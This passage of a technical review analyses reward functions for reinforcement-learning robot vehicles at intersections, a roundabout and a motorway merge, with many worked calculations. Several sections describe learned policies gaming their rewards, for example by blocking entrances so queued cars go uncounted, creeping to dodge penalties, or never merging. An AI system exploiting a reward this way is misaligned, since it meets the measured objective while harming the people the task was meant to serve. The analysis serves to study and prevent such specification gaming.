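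The best evidence for the reward is that conflicting decisions became rarer during training. In an earlier version of the study, Wang and colleagues report that about 6% of robot vehicles' decisions conflicted when these vehicles made up 60% of traffic, under 4% at 80% and under 3% at 100%. They conclude that the system seldom needs the rule. But the vehicles decide once a second, so with ten of them near the junction, a rate of 3% still means a conflicting decision every three or four seconds. Many of these may come from the same vehicle repeatedly choosing Go. Even so, a handful of bad entries can lock an intersection, so this policy is unlikely to keep it open without the rule.

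Wang and colleagues also did not remove or replace parts of the reward and retrain. A useful comparison would be a fleet that always chooses Go and leaves every refusal to the rule. Without any training, such a fleet would let the longest-waiting and longest queues through first and keep conflicting robot vehicles out of the junction. Based on the single-step calculation, it might enter at much the same moments as a fleet trained on the reward. None of the study's four baselines is such a fleet, so the results below reflect the combined effect of the reward and the rule.

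### Results against the city's signals

Wang and colleagues measured the average waiting time of all vehicles, including human-driven ones, and compared it with the waiting time under the signal program Colorado Springs uses at each intersection. The table shows the change, where a minus sign means vehicles waited less than they would have at the signals.

| Share of robot vehicles | Intersection I | Intersection II | Intersection III | Intersection IV |
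|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +15% | −42% | +41% | +16% |
| 60% | 0% | −49% | +3% | −8% |
| 70% | −26% | −49% | −3% | −10% |
| 80% | −33% | −52% | −13% | −44% |
| 90% | −41% | −53% | −11% | −52% |
| 100% | −42% | −53% | −22% | −67% |

When robot vehicles made up 50% of traffic, they performed worse than the signals at three of the four intersections. The exception was intersection II, where a 20% share was enough to outperform the signals. At shares of 70% and above, robot vehicles outperformed the signals at all four intersections, although the gain at intersection III was only 3% at a 70% share. Compared with the same intersections without signals or robot vehicles, traffic made up entirely of robot vehicles cut waiting by between 61% and 90%.

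The losses at lower shares may arise partly because the rule applies only to robot vehicles. Wang and colleagues assigned vehicles to the two groups at random, so the chance that the next three cars in a lane are all human-driven is one in eight at a 50% robot share and about one in two at 20%. While those cars pass, no vehicle in that lane takes part in the coordination.

Increasing the share of robot vehicles didn't always shorten waits. At intersection III, the improvement in waiting time shrank from 13% to 11% when the share rose from 80% to 90%. Wang and colleagues attributed such reversals to random variation between runs, and possibly to policies that had not finished learning.

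The signals fairly represent what the city has now, but they are not a hard benchmark to beat. They follow fixed phases, whereas Yan and Wu compared their vehicles with a signal plan that was tuned for each traffic setting and had no yellow time. Signals that respond to queues, as many modern ones do, would probably have narrowed the gap.

The policy also worked at intersections where it had not trained. At a four-way intersection with 24 incoming lanes, it performed as well as the traffic signals once it controlled about 60% of vehicles. At a three-way intersection, which has only four streams to coordinate, Wang and colleagues set the inputs for the missing streams to zero. The policy outperformed the signals there once it controlled 40% of vehicles, and at 90% it cut waiting by about 62.5%. A policy that had only memorised the four training sites would not do this. However, the priority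 rule needs no training and would work just as well at a new intersection.

Another group, Dong and Guo (2025), later tested the method in *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, using a smaller, symmetrical junction and traffic flows from Colorado Springs. With it, vehicles waited 61.6 seconds on average, compared with 199.3 seconds under a rule that admits whichever vehicle reaches the stop line first. Dong and Guo's own method, which adds a prediction of collision risk to the reward, reduced the average wait to 50.8 seconds.

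This supports the view that the Colorado system does more than keep order, since the first-come-first-served rule also keeps order but produced waits three times as long. That rule had no collisions, however, while the Colorado system had a collision rate of 0.19%, or roughly one for every 530 vehicles that got through. At 700 vehicles an hour, that would be more than one collision an hour. Wang and colleagues rely on other parts of the vehicle's software to prevent physical collisions, and SUMO's built-in safety checks do this in their simulations.

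The waiting times from this test may be unreliable. In a separate comparison, Dong and Guo list an average wait of 3.24 seconds and a queue of 21 vehicles for the same method, which elsewhere has a wait of 50.8 seconds and a queue of 4.6. They may have swapped two columns, or the test conditions may have differed greatly.

### Blackouts and the 5% result

The case for robot vehicles is perhaps strongest when the signals fail. Wang and colleagues simulated a blackout by switching the signals off after 100 seconds. With no robot vehicles, waiting times climbed steeply as gridlock formed. With 50% robot vehicles, waiting times stayed low and stable at all four intersections. Robot vehicles can therefore replace failed signals even at a share where they mostly perform worse than working ones.

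In a second test, some robot vehicles reverted to human-style driving after 100 seconds, as they might after a software or communications failure. Waiting times stayed low at intersection II. At the other three intersections, they stayed level only at a penetration rate of 90% and otherwise kept growing.

Wang and colleagues judged how serious the growth in average wait was by its slope. If every car stands still, the average wait rises by one second per second, so a slope near 1 indicates deadlock. Without signals or robot vehicles, the slope reached nearly 0.8. With their method it levelled off below 0.4, which they describe as effective management of congestion. That description is generous for slopes close to 0.4, because at that rate the average wait grows by 24 seconds every minute and, starting from zero, would pass the 100-second threshold in just over four minutes.

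Wang and colleagues claim that 5% robot vehicles are enough to prevent congestion at intersection I under its real demand of about 700 vehicles an hour. Without robot vehicles, congestion began at 200 vehicles an hour. If the 700 covers the whole intersection, 5% is only 35 robot vehicles an hour, or one every 103 seconds across all eight streams, and it is hard to see how so few could direct the traffic. But the figure may apply to each lane, since they elsewhere list the demand at this intersection as 1,157 vehicles per hour and lane. In that case there would be many more robot vehicles.

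The study measures congestion by the average speed inside the intersection. Cars waiting on the approaches don't lower this average, so an intersection can count as uncongested while long queues wait to enter it. The finding that a few robot vehicles can prevent congestion therefore means only that they can keep traffic moving inside the intersection. At three of the four intersections, at least 60% of vehicles had to be robot vehicles before waits were as short as with traffic signals.

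### Waiting that the reward doesn't register

The waiting-time term in the reward can also miss congestion, partly because the control zone has room for only four stationary cars per lane. A queue of forty cars can therefore produce the same reward as a queue of four.

SUMO's waiting-time counter resets to zero every time a vehicle starts moving again, as confirmed in the sumo-user mailing list's *WaintingTime* thread.

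Together, the two gaps can leave most of a long wait uncounted. Suppose a lane releases one car every 15 seconds, and everyone behind moves up one place each time. The twentieth car in line needs five minutes to get through. It spends the first four minutes outside the control zone, where its wait doesn't count. In the last minute, its recorded waiting time resets with every move, so it never exceeds 15 seconds. A robot vehicle at the head of this lane therefore receives a penalty of at most 15/200 = 0.075 for each second it stops, however long the cars behind have queued.

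As long as a queue keeps creeping forward, w stays low and the conflict penalty dominates. The average exceeds 100 seconds only when a stream has hardly moved for that long, and by then the junction is already close to gridlock.

The gaps affect the results as well as the training, because Wang and colleagues evaluate their system with the same kind of waiting time. At a red light, cars stand still for one long stretch, and all of it counts as waiting. Robot vehicles that let a few cars through at short intervals break the same delay into shorter waits, and the count restarts from zero each time. If that happened often in Colorado, the comparison favours the robot vehicles. Total travel time would settle the question, since it includes the time cars spend creeping forward and the cars beyond the 30 metres.

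SUMO's *Command 0xa4* lists the vehicle data that the simulator can supply, including alternatives that would suit a reward. One is accumulated waiting time, which adds up a vehicle's standing time over a recent period, by default the last 100 seconds, so moving up one place in the queue doesn't reset it to zero. With that default, the average could never exceed 100 seconds, and a conflicting Go could at best earn the same reward as Stop in a single step. Another alternative is time loss, which accumulates over a vehicle's trip and also captures slow driving. It has no upper limit, so a designer using it would have to make the conflict penalty large enough for the worst jams.

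## Later terms for fairness, collision risk and whole networks

Until late 2025, researchers who built on the Colorado reward left it almost unchanged. They tested it with heavy vehicles, on a network of 14 intersections and with different patterns of demand. On that network, the gains over ordinary traffic signals were modest and often turned into losses. A version from December 2025 added two terms to the reward, one for fairness between traffic streams and one for the risk of a conflict.

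### The old reward in new traffic

Islam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination*, added vans, pickups, trucks and semi-trailers to the cars at the same four intersections. Only cars could be robot vehicles. The reward still depended on the stream's average wait and on conflicts, so it treated all vehicle types alike. But a 16.5-metre semi-trailer starting from a standstill at full acceleration takes nearly ten seconds to clear a 30-metre-wide intersection, while a car takes about five.

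With 60% or more robot vehicles, waits were still shorter than under signals at all four intersections, but the reward explains only part of the improvement. At intersection II, vehicles waited an average of 61.1 seconds under signals, 25.5 seconds with the signals off and no robot vehicles, and 8.3 seconds with 80% robot vehicles. Switching off the signals therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the total reduction there.

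Rare vehicle types gained most. At a 90% robot share, trucks waited 87% less than under signals and cars 52% less. Islam and colleagues call this a "rarity advantage" and suggest that rare vehicles benefit from gaps that the robot vehicles create. The evidence is thin, because the listed demand implies that only about three trucks cross the four intersections in a 1,000-second run at that share. The vehicle mix also became lighter. At 70%, every car was already a robot vehicle, so additional robot vehicles replaced other types, and the share of semi-trailers fell from 11% to 3.7%. This shift probably explains some of the improvement at 80% and 90%.

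In *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and colleagues applied the unchanged reward to 14 intersections in Colorado Springs. Robot vehicles controlled some of them and signals controlled the rest. The table shows the average wait across the network in seconds. With signals at all 14 intersections, it was 6.17.

| Intersections controlled by robot vehicles | 40% robot vehicles | 50% | 80% |
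|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.89 | 5.86 | 5.76 |
| 4 | 6.90 | 6.63 | 5.91 |
| 6 | 6.43 | 7.92 | 6.31 |
| 8 | 5.74 | 6.11 | 5.09 |
| 10 | 5.94 | 7.02 | 5.95 |

The best result, 5.09 seconds, is 17.5% lower. In the same setting, trips completed in 500 seconds rose from 454 to 493. But handing over six intersections made waits longer at all three shares. Liu and colleagues suspect that the shape of the network, the routes and a poor choice of intersections caused the longer waits.

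Even in the best case, the sum of vehicle counts at the 14 intersections fell from 3,454 to 3,290, although more trips were completed. The three busiest intersections all handled fewer vehicles than under signals. Perhaps more short trips finished while traffic on the busiest roads slowed down. The average wait would not fully reflect such a slowdown, because it covers only the last 30 metres before an intersection.

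The results also depend on where drivers are going. In *Origin-Destination Pattern Effects on Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested eight traffic patterns with four shares of robot vehicles, which controlled two of the 14 intersections. The robot vehicles outperformed signals in only four of the 32 combinations. When 70% of traffic ran between north and south, the average wait was 11.8 seconds under signals, 7.8 seconds with 25% robot vehicles, and between 14.7 and 16 seconds at the higher shares. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that large-scale control remains "highly feasible" as patterns vary. Fan and colleagues also recommend spreading traffic evenly over all directions, the pattern with the shortest waits. Waits for that pattern were just as short under signals, however, so the reward contributed little to the result.

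None of these studies counted crashes, but Fan (2025) did so on the same network in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. With 80% robot vehicles, 0.6% of vehicles collided when robot vehicles controlled 12 intersections, compared with 2.8% in the baseline, which appears to be signals everywhere. In that baseline, raising the robot share from 20% to 80% had already cut the rate from 6.9% to 2.8%, so having more robot vehicles explains much of the total fall from 6.9% to 0.6%. Fan varied the signals, the demand and the left turns, but not the reward. The printed reward formula multiplies a negative collision term by a negative weight, which would reward collisions, but this is presumably a mistake. Even at the 0.6% rate, about one vehicle in 170 crashed despite the collision penalty.

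### How a minor stream can starve

An average can improve while one stream of traffic hardly moves. Suppose 40 cars are queuing on a main road, one leaves every two seconds, and new ones keep arriving, while a single car waits on a side road. Letting that car in holds up the main road for five seconds, which adds 200 vehicle-seconds of waiting, or about 140 after discounting at 0.99 per second. Never letting it in adds one vehicle-second every second, but discounting limits that sum to 100 however long the car waits. A learner that minimises the average or total wait therefore keeps the side-road car waiting for as long as the main queue lasts.

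The Colorado reward uses each stream's own average, which helps the side road if a robot vehicle is first in line there, because that vehicle has more and more to gain from choosing Go. However, a robot vehicle on the main road gains nothing by yielding, and if only human drivers are waiting on the side road, no learning vehicle gains by letting them go.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, Islam and Li measured starvation as the longest unbroken period in which any approach had an average wait above 60 seconds. They used 18 intersections in Colorado Springs and a 500-second window. Under the Colorado reward, the longest period ranged from 270 to 437 seconds, depending on the share of robot vehicles. Under traffic signals, it lasted all 500 seconds, although the average wait across all vehicles was only about 7 seconds.

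### The fairness term and the risk term

Islam and Li kept the old waiting term and the penalty of 1 for a conflict, which a robot vehicle pays when the fixed rule overrides its Go. From this reward they subtracted two new quantities:

- 0.2 × V, where V is the variance of the eight scaled queue lengths
- 0.5 × T for Go, where T is a threat score between 0 and 1.

The variance V measures how unequal the queues are. If one queue is full and the other seven are empty, V is about 0.11 and the penalty is 0.022 per second. Over a minute, the discounted sum comes to about 1, roughly equal to the penalty for a conflict. The penalty applies to every robot vehicle at the junction, so those on the main road now have a reason to yield.

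V has two weaknesses as a measure of fairness. Eight equally long queues have no variance, so a junction blocked on all sides incurs no fairness penalty. V also depends on how many cars are waiting but not on how long they have waited. If seven streams have three cars each and the eighth has one, releasing the single car makes the queues less equal and increases the penalty, so a lone driver on a side road must still rely on the waiting term.

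The threat score T is the number of vehicles in the first three segments of all conflicting paths, divided by 5 and capped at 1. A vehicle that chooses Go when two vehicles are in those segments therefore loses 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.2, whether or not a conflict follows.

The graded penalty gives feedback more often than a penalty for actual conflicts. If entering in this situation causes a conflict one time in ten, a vehicle trained with the old reward would have a 35% chance of making ten attempts without a penalty, in which case it would learn that the move is harmless. The graded penalty applies on every attempt. However, its size depends on the designer's choice, not on experience. In this example, the old penalty would average 0.1 per attempt, and the graded penalty adds 0.2. If its weight is too high, vehicles will pass up gaps they could safely use.

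The risk term also makes vehicles in a jam somewhat more cautious. Before it was added, a conflicting Go scored higher than Stop in a single step once the average wait exceeded 100 seconds. If Islam and Li still divide waiting times by 200, the term raises that threshold to as much as 150 seconds.

### Separating reward, observation and routing

Besides changing the reward, Islam and Li added the threat scores to each robot vehicle's observation. In a further version, a coordinator forecasts which roads will have too few robot vehicles and reduces the length that the route planner uses for those roads. Robot vehicles may then choose them if the detour adds no more than 20% to the trip. The table compares the steps at the lowest and highest shares of robot vehicles.

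| Measure and robot share | Signals | Colorado reward | New reward and observation | With routing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait, 40% | 7.1 s | 6.4 s | 5.7 s | 5.9 s |
| Average wait, 90% | 7.1 s | about 5.5 s | 3.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Longest starvation, 40% | 500 s | 437 s | 243 s | 281 s |
| Longest starvation, 90% | 500 s | 375 s | 140 s | 70 s |
| Go decisions overridden, 40% | – | 16.5% | 15.7% | 20.0% |
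| Go decisions overridden, 90% | – | 20.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The effect of routing is the easiest to isolate. With 90% robot vehicles, it halved the longest starvation but barely affected conflicts, and with 40% it made all three measures worse. Islam and Li explain that when there are few robot vehicles, sending them to one intersection leaves another without any.

The effects of the reward and the observation are harder to separate, because the study does not remove the fairness term or the risk term on its own. The threat score adds little new information, since the vehicles already observe which parts of the intersection are occupied. But with the score, the neural network does not have to learn which paths conflict and add up the vehicles on them. The fall in overridden decisions from 20.6% to 2.9% could come from the penalty, the easier observation or both. The fall also required many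 robot vehicles, as the same changes achieved almost nothing when robots made up 40% of the traffic.

The case for the fairness term is stronger. At a 40% share, the longest starvation fell by 45%, while the rate of overridden decisions hardly changed. The drop therefore can't be due to fewer conflicts, and the variance penalty is the most likely cause, though an ablation is still needed to confirm this.

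The new terms made little difference to throughput. With signals, 622 vehicles completed their trips in 500 seconds, compared with 690 to 745 under all the learned methods, including the Colorado reward.

The 20.6% for the Colorado reward is far higher than the conflict rates of 3% to 6% that Wang and colleagues reported for their own system. This may be partly because the figures have different denominators. Islam and Li divide by Go decisions only, so if vehicles mostly choose Stop, a small share of all decisions can be a large share of the Go decisions. The new network may also be more difficult.

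### Blocking unsafe actions or penalising them

All the Colorado systems that follow this design combine a penalty with a rule that blocks conflicting entries, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. Two studies from 2026 compare the approaches more directly, although every vehicle in their traffic is automated and connected. Both use a control barrier function, which combines a formula for a safety margin, such as the distance between two cars minus the required clearance, with a limit on how fast that margin may shrink. In a simple version, the margin after the next step must be at least 1 − λ times the current margin, with λ between 0 and 1.

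Engineers can use this condition as a filter, which changes an unsafe action as little as possible before the vehicle carries it out. They can also use it as a reward, in which case the vehicle carries out the unsafe action and receives a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, up to a cap.

Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, tested the barrier reward at a simulated intersection for model-sized vehicles. Their score adds a point for each vehicle that reaches its exit, subtracts one for each collision, and deducts a little for uncomfortable driving. Averaged over all the settings they tried, the barrier reward scored 7.2, compared with −2.3 for a penalty based on time to collision and −2.8 for one based on distance. With the best setting for each, the scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5, so the barrier reward's main advantage over the time-to-collision penalty is that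 it needs less tuning. Xu and Alrifaee calculated how much a safety filter would have corrected each policy, but did not run the filter.

In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) ran both on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection in Aachen, Germany. They also found that conditions that check only one step ahead can require braking too late. With λ = 0.2 and ten steps per second, a car driving towards a stationary one at 50 kilometres per hour covers 1.4 metres per step, so the condition doesn't require braking until the margin is down to about 7 metres. The car needs 16 metres to stop, even at full braking. Their new version predicts how the margin would change if all vehicles braked to a standstill along their routes, and uses the smallest value.

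They trained ten policies with each of three rewards that differed only in the safety term. The Colorado studies lack this test. The table shows collisions per kilometre without a filter.

| Safety term in the reward | Map used in training | Unfamiliar map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| Barrier, one step ahead | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Barrier, until all vehicles stop | 0.05 | 0.59 |

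On the training map, similar numbers of vehicles got through with all three, so the improvement in safety comes from the reward and not from vehicles standing still. But on an unfamiliar map, even the best reward left more than one collision every two kilometres. When Xu and colleagues applied the new filter to deliberately poor policies that collided 1.39 times per kilometre, it prevented every collision on both maps. The filter also raised the number of vehicles reaching their exits from 0.87 to 1.20 per second.

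The filter's guarantee holds only if every vehicle broadcasts its position and route without delay and obeys the filter. Human drivers do neither, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the mixed traffic in Colorado, and the Colorado rule provides no guarantee for that traffic either.

Xu and colleagues also trained the poor policies further with the filter switched on and a penalty for each correction. When they switched the filter off, the policies collided 0.04 times per kilometre, down from 0.89. Training with the new barrier reward and no filter ended with about the same collision rate, but the policies collided 0.96 times per kilometre during training.

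The filter allows any entry it can certify as safe and ignores right of way, so a designer who wants fairness between entering and circulating vehicles still has to put it in the reward. In simulations of the Aachen roundabout, filtered vehicles were more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating vehicle if it was at least 1.4 seconds away, compared with 3.9 seconds for human drivers. The median trip fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, mostly because vehicles spent less time waiting to enter. In one case, a circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second to make room.

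## A speed reward at a roundabout

A speed reward avoids the delay that weakens a count of departures, because average speed drops as soon as vehicles stop, however far they are from the end of the network. But the average includes only the vehicles the simulator counts. In *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018) trained two robot vehicles to lead traffic into a roundabout. Until they added penalties for standing still, the policy learned to block one entrance. The vehicles behind the blockage never entered the simulation, so they could not lower the average, and traffic from the other entrance sped up.

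The roundabout has a single lane. A platoon of four vehicles arrives from the west, drives around the roundabout and leaves to the west, and a platoon of three arrives from the north and leaves by the same exit. A robot vehicle leads each platoon, and the Intelligent Driver Model controls the other five vehicles. Without robot vehicles, the northern platoon cuts into the western one and forces it to brake.

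One neural network sets the acceleration of both robot vehicles once a second. Its inputs include the speeds and positions of vehicles in the roundabout and the number waiting at each entrance. Episodes last 500 seconds, and the discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a reward one minute away keeps 94% of its weight, compared with 55% in Colorado. With the penalties in place, the western robot vehicle learned to slow down on its approach to let the northern platoon go first.

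### The reward term by term

For speeds between zero and the limit, the reward at each step simplifies to

1 − √(mean of (15 − vᵢ)²) / 15 − 1.5 × S − P

Here vᵢ is the speed of each vehicle present, 15 metres per second is the speed limit, S is the number of vehicles standing still, and P is the number moving at less than 0.3 metres per second. The speed part is 1 when every vehicle drives at the limit and 0 when every vehicle has stopped.

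A stopped vehicle counts in both S and P, so it subtracts 2.5 per second from the reward, while the speed part is at most 1. If six vehicles drive at the limit and a seventh stands still, the total is 0.62 − 2.5 = −1.88. If all seven creep along at 0.31 metres per second, the total is 0.02, so the reward strongly favours having every vehicle crawl over having one stop.

Jang and colleagues write that the speed part favours a mixture of high and low speeds over roughly equal ones, and that they intended this to encourage platoons. The formula actually favours equal speeds. Suppose there are two vehicles, the speed limit is 15, and the penalties are left out. At speeds of 0 and 15, the vehicles fall short of the limit by 15 and 0, the root mean square of those shortfalls is 10.6, and the score is 1 − 10.6/15 = 0.29. If both drive at 7.5, the average speed is the same but the score is 0.50.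 The mean squared shortfall equals the square of the average shortfall plus the variance of the speeds, so at any given average speed, more variation lowers the score.

Later in the same paper, they write that squaring the shortfalls leads to a "more stable, less sparse solution". That fits the formula better, since in a sparse solution a few vehicles would account for most of the lost speed. The documentation for Flow, the library they used to connect SUMO to the learning algorithm, also describes this kind of reward as highest when all vehicles travel at the target speed.

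So the speed part of the reward doesn't explain why one platoon learned to wait for the other, but the penalties may. Suppose all seven vehicles are moving at 10 metres per second and the western four slow down to 5. The speed part falls by 0.22 per second. A northern car that has to stop and give way is penalised by at least 2.5 per second, so slowing a whole platoon for eleven seconds is worthwhile if it saves one car from standing still for one second.

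### How a blocked entrance raised the score

SUMO inserts a vehicle only if there is enough room for it and its safety gap. Otherwise it holds the vehicle in a queue outside the network and tries again in later steps. A robot vehicle that stops just after entering can therefore prevent the vehicles behind it from entering.

Jang and colleagues give no figures for the blocked entrance, but an invented example shows how blocking it could raise the reward. In normal traffic, all seven vehicles move at 8 metres per second. In the blocked case, the northern robot vehicle stands at its entrance while the western platoon drives at 15 metres per second. The robot vehicle's two followers and the next northern platoon of three are stuck outside.

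| Situation | Vehicles counted | Average speed | Speed part of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both platoons moving | 7 | 8 m/s | 0.53 |
| Northern entrance blocked | 5 | 12 m/s | 0.55 |
| Northern entrance blocked, vehicles outside counted as stopped | 10 | 6 m/s | 0.23 |

Blocking the entrance raises the average speed by half and slightly raises the speed part of the reward. If the simulator counted the five vehicles outside, both would fall well below their normal values.

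The penalties reverse the ranking because they subtract 2.5 per second for the blocking vehicle, which is inside the network. This lowers the total for the blocked entrance to −1.95. But the penalties still don't count the five vehicles outside, so there are other ways to game the reward.

For instance, a vehicle can creep instead of stopping. In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, a follow-up at the same roundabout, Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019) explain that they penalise speeds below 0.2 metres per second to stop a policy from avoiding the zero-speed penalty by creeping. Any threshold still allows some creeping, since a vehicle moving just above 0.3 metres per second covers only about 18 metres a minute and incurs neither penalty.

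The penalties can also encourage a policy to keep vehicles out of the network. Four cars queuing inside it incur a total penalty of 10 per second, but if the first stops at the edge and the other three stay outside, the penalty is only 2.5. This probably mattered little at the roundabout, where Jang and colleagues left ample time between platoons and a good policy could avoid queues. In heavier traffic, where some vehicles must wait, the same penalties would favour letting them wait outside the network, where the simulator doesn't count them.

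### Average speed in closed and open networks

Average speed is a much safer reward in a closed network, where a fixed set of vehicles circulates. Over a fixed period, a higher average always means that the vehicles cover more distance. If 20 vehicles average 5 metres per second for ten minutes, together they cover 20 × 5 × 600 = 60,000 metres, or 120 laps of a 500-metre ring. At 6 metres per second, they cover 72,000 metres, or 144 laps. On a single-lane ring, a vehicle also can't stop for long without stopping the others. Flow's description of its speed reward still refers to "vehicles in the ring", which suggests that its developers first had closed networks in mind.

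In an open network, the policy can influence how many vehicles are present. Cui and colleagues note that if vehicles entered at a constant rate, the policy with the highest average speed would also have the highest outflow and the shortest delays. But a robot vehicle can reduce the inflow by blocking the entrance.

The usual way of averaging makes this worse. It takes the average speed of the vehicles present at each moment and then averages these values over the episode, so a moment with two vehicles counts as much as a moment with forty. Suppose one policy keeps 20 vehicles moving at 8 metres per second for ten minutes. Its average is 8, and the vehicles cover 96 kilometres in total. Under another policy, 40 vehicles move at 5 metres per second for the first five minutes, and then two vehicles drive at 15 for the next five while the policy holds other traffic outside. The average is now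 (5 + 15) / 2 = 10, but the vehicles cover only 69 kilometres.

Traffic researchers have a better average for this purpose. *Constructing the fundamental diagrams of traffic flow from large-scale vehicle trajectory data* (2025) defines speed over an area and a period as the total distance vehicles travel there divided by the total time they spend there. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (2024) calls this Edie's definition. By this measure, the first policy still scores 8 metres per second, but the second scores about 5.5 (69,000 metres divided by 12,600 vehicle-seconds).

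Edie's definition weights busy and quiet periods correctly, but it doesn't account for the blocked entrance, because vehicles outside the area add neither distance nor time. A road that admits one car at a time and lets it drive at 15 metres per second scores 15 by either method, however many cars are waiting to enter.

A reward based on delay can still miss congestion if it covers only the vehicles present. Flow's reward for minimising total delay measures how far each vehicle's speed falls below the highest speed limit in the network, as a fraction of that limit, and subtracts the average from 1. The result equals the vehicles' average speed divided by that limit.

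### Counting the vehicles outside

A more direct remedy is to time each vehicle from when it is due to enter. *Highway Congestion Reduction through Reinforcement Learning Based Eulerian Headway Control* (Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues, 2024) measures average speed this way for motorway traffic. If a vehicle is due at second 100, enters at second 160 and leaves at second 180 after driving 300 metres, its average speed is 300 / 80 = 3.75 metres per second. Timing it from its actual entry would give 300 / 20 = 15 metres per second.

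These averages can be calculated only after each trip ends, so the team trained its controller on a related quantity that updates at every step. Each vehicle adds a penalty equal to the fraction by which its speed falls below the speed limit, and vehicles waiting outside count as stopped. The total is divided by a constant, not by the number of vehicles present.

Ignoring the constant, this correction gives the right ranking in the invented roundabout example. Seven vehicles at 8 metres per second lose 7 × 7/15, or about 3.3 vehicle-seconds every second. With the entrance blocked, the robot vehicle and the five vehicles outside lose 6. Veksler and colleagues compared ways of controlling traffic, not different rewards, so their results don't show how much this correction changes what a policy learns.

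According to the sumo-user mailing list thread *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues*, SUMO records the time a vehicle waits to enter the network as departure delay, and counts time loss separately, starting only when the vehicle enters. A designer who rewards low time loss in an open network therefore has to include departure delay as well, or the policy can still gain by keeping vehicles out.

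Even a reward that counts every vehicle can favour some at the expense of others. *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a speed reward that gave automated and human-driven vehicles equal weight. Training could get stuck on a policy in which automated vehicles stopped far from the intersection and human drivers crossed without any cross traffic. The stopped vehicles were inside the simulation in this case, but the speed of the others made up for them. The remedy was a small penalty for any automated vehicle that drove below 1 metre per second with no vehicle in front of it.

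### Results in the model city

Jang and colleagues tested their policies in the University of Delaware's Scaled Smart City, a 1:25 model in which cameras track the vehicles' positions. They had trained one policy without added noise and another with random noise added to its observations and accelerations, to prepare it for differences between the simulator and physical vehicles. The table compares both policies with a run in which the human-driver model controlled every vehicle.

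| Control | Average speed | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driver model only | 0.26 m/s | 15.71 s | 23.99 s |
| Policy trained without noise | 0.22 m/s | 15.68 s | 20.62 s |
| Policy trained with noise | 0.23 m/s | 14.81 s | 18.68 s |

The policy trained with noise shortened the average time by about 6% and the longest time by 22%. It also lowered average speed, which the reward was meant to encourage, by about 12%, so average speed alone would make the policy look worse.

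These results look contradictory because the vehicles drove the same routes in every run. If average speed meant total distance divided by total time, it would have risen when the average time fell. Multiplying average speed by average time gives 4.1 metres per vehicle for the human-driver model and 3.4 metres for the policy trained with noise, so the speeds must be some other kind of average, which Jang and colleagues don't specify.

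Unequal trips could explain part of the difference. If two vehicles take 10 and 20 seconds to drive 4 metres, their speeds are 0.4 and 0.2 metres per second, so the average speed is 0.30 and the average time is 15 seconds. If both take 14 seconds instead, the average time falls, but so does the average speed, to 0.29. Fast trips raise the average speed more than they lower the average time. Trips under the human-driver model seem to have varied more, since the longest took over 50% more time than the average.

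The evidence for the time savings is thin. The figures for each policy come from three runs and those for the human-driver model from only one, with no measure of how much the runs varied. Jang and colleagues describe the test as relatively limited, because the vehicles always started from the same line-up. The figures for the policy trained without noise may also be too favourable, because the team had to repeat tests of that policy several times after collisions, according to the project's web page, *Simulation to scaled city*. That policy did worse on physical vehicles even though, according to the same page, it had earned slightly more reward in simulation than the policy trained with noise.

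Chalaki and colleagues later ran a larger test with random platoon sizes and starting times, with 47 runs for the human-driver model and between 18 and 37 for each policy. This time, training with random noise in observations and accelerations made trips 9.2% longer than under the human-driver model, while training without noise made them 3.5% shorter. The follow-up also used a different algorithm, stronger acceleration noise and extra penalties for jerky driving and speeding, but the reversal is still a good reason not to rely on the three earlier runs.

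Chalaki and colleagues had more success with an adversary, a second learner that earned reward by disturbing the first during training. The policy trained against an adversary that could disturb both observations and accelerations shortened trips by 6.3% without a crash. Disturbing only observations produced the policy that saved the most time, 9.6%, but it had ten crashes in 26 runs. Their reward formula penalized stopping, creeping, jerky driving and speeding, but not collisions.

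## A speed reward at a motorway merge

Suppose 20 cars are driving along a motorway at 25 metres per second while a robot vehicle waits on the on-ramp. If the robot vehicle stays there, the average speed of all 21 vehicles is 20 × 25 / 21 = 23.8 metres per second. If it merges and everyone slows to 22, the average is 22. A reward equal to average speed is therefore higher when the robot vehicle never joins the motorway. Blocking the roundabout entrance raised the average by keeping vehicles out of the count, but here the simulator does count the stuck vehicle. The average is still higher because one stopped vehicle lowers it less than slowing all the traffic does.

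Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that policies learn this trick once their neural networks are large enough.

Travel time ranks the two outcomes differently only once the robot vehicle has waited long enough. A 700-metre trip takes 28 seconds at 25 metres per second and 31.8 seconds at 22. After the robot vehicle has waited five minutes, the average for the 21 vehicles is 41 seconds and still growing. For the first 108 seconds of the wait, however, the average is lower than if the vehicle had merged. A reward based on commute time would therefore also favour blocking the ramp if the runs were short enough.

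The higher reward for blocking also depends on few vehicles being stuck. With two stationary vehicles on the ramp, the average speed is 22.7, but with three it is 21.7, which is lower than with merging. In general, blocking earns a higher reward than merging as long as the stuck vehicles' share of the total is smaller than the fraction by which merging would slow everyone down, here 12%. A long queue on the ramp would remove the incentive, unless most of it waited outside the simulated network.

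### What larger networks learned to do

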